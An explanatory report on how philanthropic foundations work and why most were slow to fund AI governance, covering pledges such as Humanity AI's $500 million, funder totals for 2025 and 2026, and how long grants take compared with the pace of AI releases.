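# Why philanthropic foundations have been slow to fund AI governance, and what faster engagement would involve

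## What do foundations do, and what counts as AI governance?

A philanthropic foundation is a charitable body that gives money to other organisations, usually from a fortune that one donor, family or company has set aside. AI governance means the laws, standards, oversight bodies and company practices that determine how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the research and advocacy that shape them. Some foundations fund work on AI governance, but most have given it little, even as AI has spread through offices, schools and hospitals. People in philanthropy disagree about why, and about whether the delay was a mistake.

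### How a private foundation works

The best-known funders in this field are American, so the definitions that matter come from American law. The US tax authority, the IRS, splits charities into two classes. Public charities run things like hospitals and schools, or raise money from many sources. Private foundations typically have one major source of money, and most of them mainly make grants to others. In the tax year 2020, according to the IRS's *Exempt Organization Tax Statistics* (2024), private foundations held $1.27 trillion in assets and paid out $92.3 billion in gifts and grants. They filed almost 104,000 returns, but only 2% of those came from foundations with $100 million or more. The smallest rarely have any paid staff, as the political theorist Rob Reich notes in an essay for Boston Review, *What Are Foundations For?*

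A large foundation usually keeps its wealth in an endowment, a pool of investments whose returns pay for its grants. The MacArthur Foundation's *Investments* page lists assets of $9.2 billion at the end of 2024. A foundation's payout is the share of its assets that it spends each year, and US law sets a minimum of about 5%. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that spends less owes a tax of 30% on the shortfall, and a further 100% if it has still not made up the shortfall within 90 days of a formal notice. Running costs count towards the minimum, so grantees receive somewhat less than 5% of the assets when a foundation's payout is 5%.

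Foundations can spend more than the floor requires. The MacArthur Foundation first budgeted $457 million for charitable spending in 2025, a 5% rate according to its *Transparency for Accountability*. It then promised at least 6%, and its *FAQ* estimates that it reached 7.1%, counting certain charitable investments. Higher spending makes it harder for a board to preserve its endowment. According to the Kresge Foundation's *2025 Financials*, the foundation aims to earn more than it loses to grants, running costs and inflation combined. Its endowment returned 7.1% a year over the decade to 2025. Had it spent exactly 5% each year, only about two percentage points would have been left to cover inflation.

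A board of trustees or directors governs the foundation. The donor and the donor's relatives may fill it, and the law requires no seats for the public. Staff usually work in programs, each with its own subject and budget. For anyone seeking money, the key person is the program officer, who finds, assesses and recommends grants in one subject area. The board usually makes the final decision, according to the explainer *Grantmaking Decisions*, though practice varies a lot. *Benchmarking Program Officer Roles and Responsibilities* (Buteau, Glickman and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 150 program officers at US foundations that gave at least $5 million a year. About half had 40 or more grants open at once. Nine in ten said their leadership accepted their recommendations often or very often, but only 28% felt free to take much risk in choosing whom to fund. The survey dates from 2016 and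 more than a quarter of the foundations were community foundations, which are public charities, so the exact figures may not apply to Ford or MacArthur. Still, if leaders mostly approve what program officers recommend, a subject that no program officer covers is unlikely to get many grants.

Grants come in two main forms. A project grant pays for a defined piece of work, while general operating support can be spent on any part of the recipient's work, including rent and salaries. The MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* describes a program that gives general operating support "whenever possible" but takes no unsolicited proposals, so a new organisation has to get a program officer's attention some other way. Coefficient Giving, a large funder and adviser called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, opened its AI governance program to applications from anyone but set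 a higher bar for general support than for projects. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, says this is because a whole organisation is harder to assess than a single project. It also asked applicants for a theory of change, meaning an account of how the grant would lead to the result the funder wants. A first grant would typically run for one or two years at $200,000 to $2 million a year.

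### Givers that are not quite foundations

Several funders in this field have a different legal form. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity, so the donor needs no board or staff. According to the IRS, the charity legally controls the money once the donor has paid it in, and the donor can only advise on where it goes.

In a pooled fund, several donors pay into one fund and make grants from it jointly. The main example in AI is Humanity AI, whose backers include the MacArthur, Ford and Mellon foundations. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a separate charity, manages the fund and hires its small staff, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Members can also make their own AI grants outside the fund.

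Omidyar Network, set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, is partly a foundation and partly a philanthropic company. Its *How We Invest* describes these as two "checkbooks". The foundation makes grants to nonprofits. The company can also buy stakes in start-ups and fund ballot initiatives and social welfare organisations, which can lobby more freely than charities under US law.

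Coefficient Giving mainly advises donors, investigating and recommending grants that other people fund. Most of the money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, though Coefficient also directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, as Tuna explained in the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient's staff do the work that program officers would otherwise do inside the foundation, which is an unusual arrangement for a giver of this size.

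### Four kinds of governance grant, and their neighbours

Some AI governance funding supports policy research. In May 2026 Humanity AI gave the AI Now Institute $500,000 for research and policy strategies on accountability for AI's effects on labor, climate and government, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). In its call, Coefficient asked for policy proposals detailed enough for lawmakers to debate and carry out, and for legal work on questions such as who is liable when an AI system does damage.

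Funders also pay for independent testing of AI models. Eric Sears and Leah Castleberry, who run MacArthur's technology program, explain the two usual forms in *Oversight to Advance a People-Centered Future with AI*. An evaluation assesses a system's safety and risks broadly, while an audit checks it against a defined standard or regulation. They accept that AI companies must take part in both, but they would not rely on the companies to set up and maintain the methods, given the companies' incentives and record.

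Advocacy is the work of pressing legislators, regulators and companies to adopt a rule, and litigation does something similar through the courts, for instance by testing whether an existing law on discrimination already covers an automated hiring tool. Humanity AI's grant to the Center for Democracy and Technology, another $500,000, pays for advocacy and engagement with regulators on civil rights and liberties. (Tax law limits how far foundation money may go towards lobbying.)

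Public deliberation is the least familiar kind of AI governance work. Humanity AI put $3 million into AI Civics, which the research institute Data & Society leads with the Digital Public Library of America. The first phase will bring people together in libraries across the United States to discuss how communities can have a say in how AI is created and used.

AI adoption grants, unlike governance grants, help charities or the people they serve to use AI tools. MacArthur funds the two through separate programs. Its Technology in the Public Interest program funds governance, while a newer program, described in the MacArthur Foundation's *AI Opportunity*, covers young people and work in Chicago, community-centered AI and AI applications for nonprofits. Foundations also use AI in their own offices. Coffman, in *Artificial Intelligence and Philanthropy*, cites a 2025 survey of 215 foundation leaders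 in which 81% reported some use of AI and 4% reported systematic use across the organisation. A foundation can fund AI adoption and use AI itself without funding any AI governance.

Some grants are hard to classify. Humanity AI gave $500,000 to Student Defense to develop practical guidance for colleges that are adopting AI. The guidance helps colleges use the tools, but it also becomes an informal standard if enough of them follow it. A workable test is whether the funder wants to change rules or practices that apply beyond the grantee and its clients. AI Now and the Center for Democracy and Technology pass easily, and Student Defense probably passes. Kinfolk Tech, a grantee in the same round that works on art, technology and collective memory, seems not to. All four grants count towards the same announced total, so a headline figure for "AI philanthropy" can be much larger than the amount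 that goes to governance.

The other neighbouring field is technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems themselves behave as their developers intend. Coefficient has run a separate *Request for Proposals* for it, with a focus on systems that might pursue goals nobody meant them to have. The two fields overlap in testing. Coefficient's governance call has a category called "technical AI governance" that includes model evaluations, security standards for AI developers and the protection of model weights (the files that hold a trained model). Engineers can use a test to decide what to fix, and regulators can use the same test to decide what to forbid. It seems fair to count a test as governance when outsiders can use the result to hold a company to a standard. But funders do not always sort their grants this way. Tuna describes technical and policy safeguards as a single aim of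 Coefficient's AI safety work, so a total for "AI safety" has to be broken down in the same way as a total for "AI philanthropy".

### Two groups of funders

Established foundations, such as Ford, MacArthur and Packard, are those whose wealth predates the AI boom and does not come from AI companies. Several of them came to AI through "public interest technology", a movement to bring technical skill into government and charities and to make technology serve the public. In The Bridgespan Group's *Public Interest Technology in the Age of AI* (2026), Katy Knight, who heads the Siegel Family Endowment, recalls a 2018 gathering under Ford's then president, Darren Walker, as a seminal moment. When people asked whether generative AI needed a field of its own, Knight's reaction was "absolutely not". Funders with this background tend to treat AI as a continuation of older problems of power, rights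 and inequality. They worry about systems already used in healthcare, finance and education, and Sears and Castleberry are openly wary of company leaders who alternate between presenting AI as a cure for everything and as a threat to humanity's future.

Catastrophic-risk funders, of which Coefficient is the most prominent and the Survival and Flourishing Fund is another, give chiefly to reduce extreme risks from AI. The premise of Coefficient's governance call is that AI could cause catastrophic harm soon, "e.g. in the next 15 years", through misuse or loss of control. The call excludes governance work without major relevance to such risks, which would rule out a fair amount of what MacArthur supports. Smaller funders share this outlook, including EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which grew out of the effective altruism movement and typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals and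 new projects. The two groups overlap on testing, although they would test for different things. MacArthur wants evaluation and auditing that center on communities and on harm in daily life, while Tuna's examples are tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or dangerous biology.

### Why anyone expects foundations to act

Foundations answer to neither shareholders nor voters. The judge Richard Posner criticised the perpetual foundation for this, calling it "a completely irresponsible institution, answerable to nobody". Reich quotes Posner but defends foundations because of this independence. Companies produce too few public goods, such as clean air, because they cannot charge everyone who benefits. Governments do supply such goods, but elected politicians tend to fund what the median voter wants. Donors can fund what both neglect. Reich concedes that the gaps then get filled according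 to the tastes of the rich, and puts more weight on a second argument, about time. Companies are expected to show investors results every quarter and politicians face elections, whereas an endowment can fund a risky experiment for many years and leave government or business to take over whatever works. Public libraries and the 911 emergency number spread in this way.

*Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich in Boston Review, argues that this idea of accountability is too formal, because informal pressures constrain even federal judges. If this is right, foundations are less free than Posner and Reich suppose.

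Much AI governance work seems to have no customer. A company may pay for a test of its own model, but the tester then depends on that company for income, and the patients or job applicants the model affects are in no position to commission a test themselves. Tuna argues that commercial incentives to make AI more capable are extremely strong and that nothing comparable rewards safe deployment. Sears, writing after the EU agreed its AI Act in December 2023, pointed to the large sums technology companies were spending on lobbying and concluded that civil society groups would need the attention of private foundations for the foreseeable future. Tuna and Sears both direct money in this field, so their views are to be expected, but the point about incentives seems right.

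Reich's stronger argument fits AI less well because it rests on patience, and rules for a technology that changes every few months may be needed quickly. Foundations are also under no pressure to use their freedom. A company that misreads its market loses customers, but a foundation that ignores AI can meet its 5% payout with other grants and face no penalty. In an example Tuna gives from another field, Coefficient identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it decided to wait for more data and research. Lead does irreversible harm to children's brains, and Tuna said of the delay that "those are years we can't get back".

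## When did foundations start funding AI governance, and how much do they give?

Coefficient Giving made its first grant on AI risk in 2015, years before most large foundations took an interest in the subject. Foundation funding for AI research goes back much further, to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name.

### From Dartmouth to OpenAI

In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer conference at Dartmouth College. Their proposal contains the first known use of the term "artificial intelligence", according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. McCarthy wanted $13,500 for two months. Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks and called it "a modest gamble". Morison wrote that the ideas were still difficult to grasp and that people at the foundation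 hesitated to risk a substantial sum. The conference met in 1956 and was the high point of Rockefeller's support for computer science. After that, military and corporate research increasingly drove the industry, and foundation money mattered less.

The Dartmouth grant paid for research into thinking machines, not their governance. Large grants for work on the risks of AI came almost sixty years later. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a young nonprofit in Boston, published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk committed $10 million after seeing how many leading AI researchers had signed it. The institute then chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Many of the projects were technical,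 such as teaching AI systems to learn people's preferences by observing them. A few were closer to governance, including a new research center on AI policy at Oxford and Cambridge and a study of how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control".

Some of that $7 million came from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called. It had named AI risk a priority cause in March 2015, according to *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) by GiveWell, a charity evaluator and one of the two organisations from which Open Philanthropy grew. The institute had planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's money in the first round. Open Philanthropy's staff followed the selection closely and decided that the good proposals merited more funding than that, so they added $1,186,000 in August, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* (2015).

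OpenAI was also founded in 2015, as a nonprofit. Donors gave it about $137 million over the first four years, roughly a third of it from Musk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Donors could see their gifts as a kind of governance funding, because OpenAI's charter promised to avoid a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". But the money built an AI developer, and in 2019 OpenAI restructured as a "capped-profit" company under a nonprofit board to raise more than donors could give. Large foundations now ask Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI, how they can know the lab won't "pull an OpenAI" when she approaches them.

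### Small grants from established foundations

The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, was one of the first established foundations in this field. It helped fund the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which opened in 2016 with $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. That center mainly does technical research. In January 2017, a group of donors launched the sizeable Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, with the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center as its academic homes.

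Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) lists $27 million in pledges to the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund: $10 million each from Omidyar Network and LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, $5 million from the Knight Foundation, and $1 million each from the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta. The two established foundations, Knight and Hewlett, accounted for $6 million, or 22%. The fund's first round of $7.6 million went to nine organisations and concentrated on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*.

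The initiative received nearly all the money it was promised. It received $26 million between 2017 and 2022, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). That averages a little more than $4 million a year. By comparison, Blackstone chief executive Stephen Schwarzman alone gave MIT $350 million for a college of computing in 2018.

Open Philanthropy was already working on a larger scale. In 2019 it committed $55 million over five years, about twice the size of the whole 2017 fund, to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research center at Georgetown University. This was the largest governance grant of the period, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset one author compiled in 2026.

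Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller supported people who studied the harm existing AI systems were doing. The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had documented racial and gender bias in facial recognition, and their findings led Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back from the technology in 2020. When Gebru started the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021, it raised $3.7 million from Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, the Kapor Center and Open Society Foundations. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League received at least $1.9 million from Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, Sloan and Mozilla. In May 2023, Knight committed $30 million to an institute at Georgetown to inform policymakers about ethical technology. These figures come from an article in the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

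Some of the small grants went to unusually influential people. Sears, who oversees MacArthur's AI grants and so is not a neutral judge, said that Gebru, Buolamwini and others like them had "really caught the attention of policymakers". Anamitra Deb of Omidyar Network was less optimistic in the same article, calling philanthropy "just a drop in the bucket" compared with the companies and regulators.

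### The pledges of 2023 and 2025

On November 1, 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists the pledge among other measures. The ten foundations were Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Omidyar Network, Mozilla, Kapor, Open Society Foundations, Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons and the Wallace Global Fund. They took up five aims Harris had set out, from protecting democratic rights to supporting international rules on AI. One of the five, using AI to improve people's lives, is partly about adopting AI.

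It is hard to tell how much of the $200 million was new. The foundations' announcement, the MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, gives no end date, amount for each foundation, or split between new and existing grants. Its examples illustrate "some of the ongoing work", which "builds on years of investment". This wording suggests a fair part of the sum was already in the foundations' budgets.

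In October 2025 another group of ten launched Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. Six had also joined the 2023 pledge: Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Omidyar Network, Mozilla and Kapor. Mellon, Doris Duke, Lumina and the Siegel Family Endowment were new, and the other four funders from the 2023 pledge did not take part. Adding the two sums would be a mistake because the membership overlaps so much and the first pledge had no end date.

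Humanity AI covers more than AI governance. Its five areas are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. Members must make grants in at least one of them, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). A foundation could therefore meet its commitment with grants for artists or schools. The MacArthur Foundation announced the launch without saying how the money would be split between the pooled fund and members' own "aligned" grants. The pooled fund's first grants, in May 2026, came to $8 million for 12 organisations, with another $10 million set aside for an open call, according to the Ford Foundation. If later rounds are of a similar size, most of the $500 million will be aligned grants.

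The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*, which announces the foundation's first aligned grants, describes the $500 million as "new investments". That is a stronger claim than anyone made in 2023, but outsiders would struggle to test it. Ford and MacArthur were already funding this kind of work, and an aligned grant in 2026 may replace one they would have made anyway. Testing the claim would require comparing each member's AI grants before and after the pledge.

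Funders in this field have a mixed record of meeting their pledges. The 2017 fund delivered $26 million of its $27 million. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, pledged about $160 million at its launch in 2022, but *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants before the exchange collapsed that November. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the plan seems never to have materialised and is no longer on its website.

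### What funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026

The most complete current list of funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* from Manifund, an online platform where people propose AI safety projects and donors fund them in public. The November 1, 2026 edition covers 13 funders, including Manifund itself. Many of the figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Who or what it is | Given in 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) |
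| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser, mainly to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled money from more than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn of Skype, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
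| Lightcone Commons | Joint funding rounds, launched in 2026 | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Foundation of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | Funding platform | 6 | 8 |
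| Transformative AI Fund | Part of EA Funds | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Sum of the rows** | | **566** | **1,852** |

The rows add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, more than three times as much. Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total.

Neither sum measures AI governance funding, partly because the rows overlap. Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. Tallinn and Moskovitz both fund Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz is supplying $29 million of the latter's 2026 main round. Manifund believes this double counting does not change the broad picture, which seems fair for a total of this size.

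A bigger problem is that the figures cover more than AI governance. Every large row includes technical safety research, and some include other causes altogether. Coefficient's 2025 figure combines $324 million from its AI fund with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks generally, and the $1 billion for 2026 is its allocation to all catastrophic risks, including engineered pandemics. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $35 million appears to be everything it gave that year. Coefficient's public database also leaves out some of its AI grants, including one of $160 million announced in July 2026, so totals based on it are too low.

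The 2026 column also mixes money already granted with plans. The OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI resilience grantees by November 1, and Manifund estimated the $250 million figure, starting from the $130 million in grants the foundation said in June it was finalising. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page it has since taken down. Macroscopic's figure is an upper limit, and Astralis had raised $60 million of its $100 million by August. These four rows make up about a third of the 2026 total.

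None of the 13 is an established foundation. In July 2026 the bulletin's compiler said that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new funders. The November figures mostly support this. Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were all active by 2019, though some had other names then. Astralis is a partial exception because it pools money from donors in several countries, some of whom may be new to the subject. Beckers, which promised €50 million over three to seven years in September 2026, is another, but the foundation behind that promise has supported AI safety groups since 2023.

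### Why there is no proper count

Nothing like the bulletin exists for established foundations. Candid, a nonprofit formerly called the Foundation Center, collects data on American grants, but there appears to be no published count of AI governance grants in its data. *Key takeaways from Giving USA on 2025 philanthropy trends* (Uchida, 2026), written for Candid, breaks down the year's giving by source and by type of recipient, but the types are broad classes such as religion, education and health, and AI is not among them. Candid does survey foundations about AI, but *Will foundations soon use AI to screen grant applications?* (Mika, 2025) reports on their own use of the technology in grantmaking.

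Finding AI governance grants in the foundations' own databases would be slow, because program officers file grants under the program that pays for them. The Packard Foundation has given $450,000 in two grants to a series of meetings at which leading scientists discuss AI risks. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* (2026) lists the 2025 grant under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". In August 2026 the Gates Foundation gave $114,000 to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, towards an index of how widely people use generative AI. The foundation's *Partnership on AI* (2026) labels the topic "Data Infrastructure". Someone searching for AI as a topic would miss all three grants.

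Older grants are even harder to trace. Ford set up its present programs in 2018, and earlier grants with no obvious place in the new structure are labeled "Other Grantmaking", according to a note in the Ford Foundation's *General support to strengthen the social sector by advancing knowledge about philanthropy* (2026). This makes it difficult to establish how much Ford spent on AI before the boom, the baseline needed to judge its later pledges.

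Searching for "AI" in the text of each grant would produce the opposite error, counting too many grants as governance funding. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation made 149 AI grants worth more than $75 million in 2025, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025). Recipients include Digital Green, which offers AI-based advice to small farmers, and a United Nations office that is planning centers to spread access to AI. The foundation links the portfolio to its work on global AI governance, but much of the portfolio funds AI adoption, and separating the two would require reading each grant.

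Manifund has tried to improve the data on AI safety grants with Trace, a database it launched in August 2026. By November, Trace listed more than 4,900 grants worth $3.5 billion. Its listed sources are mostly catastrophic-risk funders, with some tax filings, and do not include Candid. AI software assigned most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports governance grants separately, with yearly totals rising from $0.4 million in 2018 to $1.5 million in 2020, $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023, a roughly 46-fold increase. Starting from 2018 exaggerates the growth, because the series skips 2019, the year of the Georgetown grant. That grant alone averages $11 million a year over its five years, more than the series total for 2022. Growth since 2019 has therefore been much less than 46-fold. The dataset also draws heavily on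 catastrophic-risk funders, so grants like those to Gebru and Buolamwini may well be missing.

The same author finds that government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up national institutes. The government grants in the dataset total about $340 million over several years. Coefficient directed more than that in 2025 alone, so philanthropy is probably the larger source again.

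### How large are the sums?

American foundations gave $117.15 billion in 2025, according to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). Humanity AI's $500 million over five years averages $100 million a year, or $10 million for each of its ten members. That $100 million equals about 85 cents for every $1,000 American foundations gave in 2025.

A far more generous estimate, counting the bulletin's whole 2025 sum of $566 million and a full year of Humanity AI as governance funding from American foundations, comes to $666 million, or 0.57%. Grants that neither source covers would raise the figure, but they would have to total another $500 million a year to bring it to 1%. The true share for governance is probably well below that, because so much of the $566 million pays for technical work.

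US foundations hold $1.8 trillion in assets, according to Buchanan and Smith Arrillaga (2026), in *We’re researchers tracking the nonprofit crisis. Philanthropy’s response is not enough*. Spending an extra 0.1% of those assets in a year would release $1.8 billion, almost as much as all 13 funders in the bulletin expect to give in 2026. In the survey behind the article, 65% of independent foundations called their payout this year "typical".

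Grants for using AI compete with governance grants for foundations' attention. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others promised $1 billion over 15 years, or about $67 million a year, for AI tools that help public defenders, social workers and similar staff. That yearly amount plus McGovern's $75 million, some of which goes to policy, exceeds Humanity AI's yearly average. The Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote in February 2025 that "only a tiny sliver" of philanthropy went to the governance of technology, even as many large foundations urged their grantees to try AI tools. The article gives no figure, but the shares above are consistent with that description.

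All these sums are small compared with what the companies spend. The same article puts the cost of training Google's Gemini at $191 million, nearly twice Humanity AI's yearly average, and reports that the big technology companies planned to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI. Even $20 billion would be 200 times that average. The article's figures are from early 2025, and today's are certainly higher. The ratio is not very useful, though, because writing a rule or auditing a model costs much less than building one. Mike Kubzansky, then head of Omidyar Network, argued that a funder who fills the right gaps does not need as much money as "the big dogs". The companies' spending on lobbying and policy research would be a better comparison.

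### Were foundations slow?

Catastrophic-risk funders started early, though one can object to what they chose to support. Open Philanthropy made AI a priority more than seven years before ChatGPT, and its spending on technical safety alone peaked at almost $82 million in 2021, when few people outside the industry had used a language model.

Some established foundations also started early. Knight and Hewlett contributed to a governance fund in 2017, and Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller were funding critics of facial recognition by 2021. Their grants were small, and few other foundations joined them. The 2023 and 2025 coalitions have 14 members between them, while around 2,000 American private foundations hold $100 million or more. Others certainly make AI grants on their own, as Knight does, but there is no count of how many.

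Foundations can raise their spending quickly when they see an emergency. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, they increased their giving by 15.6% after inflation, according to Buchanan and Smith Arrillaga. They responded more slowly to ChatGPT. The first joint pledge came a year after its release and may have contained little new money. The second came almost three years after the release. The pandemic was an easier case because the need was visible everywhere and existing charities could spend the money at once. Still, it seems reasonable to call established foundations as a group slow, if that refers to the amount they gave and the number that took part.

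The relabelling of old grants complicates this verdict. If much of the $200 million in 2023 was already committed, the ten foundations had been funding AI work for longer, and in larger amounts, than the pledge suggested. But they would also have changed their plans less in response to the technology's rise than they seemed to.

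## How does the time a grant takes compare with the pace of AI?

After a foundation decides to fund AI governance, its grants still take months to arrive. Deciding on a proposal often takes three to six months, the contract and payment take about another month, and a grantee that has to recruit may need five months more. In 2025, AI companies were releasing new models every two or three months. The delay matters less for some work than for other work, because legislatures and new organisations are slow too.

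### From strategy to payment

A foundation's board and staff decide which subjects to fund before they consider any applicant. A foundation with no program on AI has to create one or expand an existing program to cover it. This strategy review may be the longest stage for a foundation new to the subject, but published timelines tend to start with an applicant's first contact and so leave it out.

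Many foundations then require an invitation before anyone can apply. For example, the Friends Provident Foundation, a British grantmaker, required organisations seeking a decision in March 2027 to make contact by August 7, 2026, meet staff online by the end of September and submit a first application by October 7, according to its *Application timeframes*. An organisation that made contact on the last day would wait about seven months for an answer.

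The proposal may come in two stages. Applicants to one call for university projects had to register by December 1, 2025 and send a concept note by February 17, 2026, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Funding opportunity*. Only finalists would then write a full proposal.

Staff next carry out due diligence, checking the plan and the organisation behind it. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, while complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. Senior staff then often decide within a week or two. Open Philanthropy's *Grantmaking Process*, an older version of the same page, gives a wider range, from a week or less for some small or urgent grants to nine months or more for complicated ones. Paperwork can be harder for newcomers because some funders, such as the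 MacArthur Foundation, ask for audited financial statements with a proposal, and an organisation founded last year may not have any.

At many foundations the recommendation must also wait for a board meeting. The board of the Lilly Endowment, a large Indiana foundation, considers grants in March, June, September, November and December, and the review can take three to six months. Boards often need their papers at least a month ahead, according to *How long does it take to get foundation funding?*, Dartmouth's advice to its academics. If Lilly's board works this way, a proposal ready in late May will miss the June meeting and wait until September. The smaller Brinson Foundation has only spring and fall cycles, so missing one could delay an applicant by half a year.

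The contract and payment are fairly quick. The Brinson Foundation sends an agreement within two weeks of the board meeting, according to its *Grantseekers*. The Joyce Foundation pays at the end of the month following the meeting, according to its *Step 3*. At Coefficient Giving, the median time from formal approval to payment in 2024 was 22 days for American nonprofits, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad. The longer wait for universities matters for AI governance because they do a good deal of the policy research.

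Those are the funders' own figures, and some applicants wait much longer. In a 2018 survey of thousands of nonprofits, reported in GrantStation's *Expectations Versus Reality in Applying for Grants*, more than 60% said a decision took between one and six months, but almost 14% said ten to twelve months and nearly 10% said more than a year. Waits may have shortened since then. Government grants can take even longer. The National Library of Medicine, a US agency that funds health research, tells applicants to expect at least nine months between the deadline and a decision.

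A grantee that needs new staff then has to find them. Humanity AI took a little over five months after applications closed to name its first executive director. The deadline was February 22, 2026, according to the advertisement, *Executive Director*. The initiative named Beth Goldberg on July 29, according to Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026). A junior researcher would probably take less time to find.

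Given the combined length of these stages, an organisation with staff already in place could start work four to seven months after sending its proposal. One that has to hire would need roughly nine months to a year. Neither estimate includes the strategy review or the wait for an invitation.

### Humanity AI's first year

Humanity AI had to set up a new fund as well as choose grantees, so its timeline is longer than a single grant's. It is still a useful case because it is the largest joint commitment established foundations have made on AI, and because most of its dates are public.

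| Date | Event | Days since launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 14, 2025 | Ten foundations announce the $500 million pledge | 0 |
| February 22, 2026 | Applications close for the executive director's post | 131 |
| May 12, 2026 | The pooled fund announces its first grants | 210 |
| July 29, 2026 | Humanity AI names its executive director | 288 |
| September 10, 2026 | The open call begins | 331 |
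| October 21, 2026 | The open call closes | 372 |

The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) gives the launch date, and a later Mellon announcement gives the date of the first grants.

The fund gave ten organisations $500,000 each and put $3 million into AI Civics, the program of public discussions in libraries, for a total of $8 million. The funders' joint release puts the number of grantee organisations at 12, which fits if both AI Civics partners are included. Besides the four recipients already described, the $500,000 grants went to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Partnership on AI, the Pulitzer Center, TechEquity and the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice. Their work includes foreign policy analysis and training journalists to report on AI.

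After 210 days, or 11.5% of the five years, the fund had awarded 1.6% of the $500 million. Including the $10 million set aside for the open call, it had allocated 3.6%. These percentages make the initiative look slower than it was, because they leave out members' aligned grants. According to the MacArthur Foundation, members planned to begin those as early as fall 2025, without waiting for the pooled fund to hire anyone. MacArthur's first set came to $10 million, more than the pooled fund's whole first round. MacArthur gave $2 million each to the Brookings Institution, the London School of Economics and AI Now, which received four times as much from MacArthur as from the pool.

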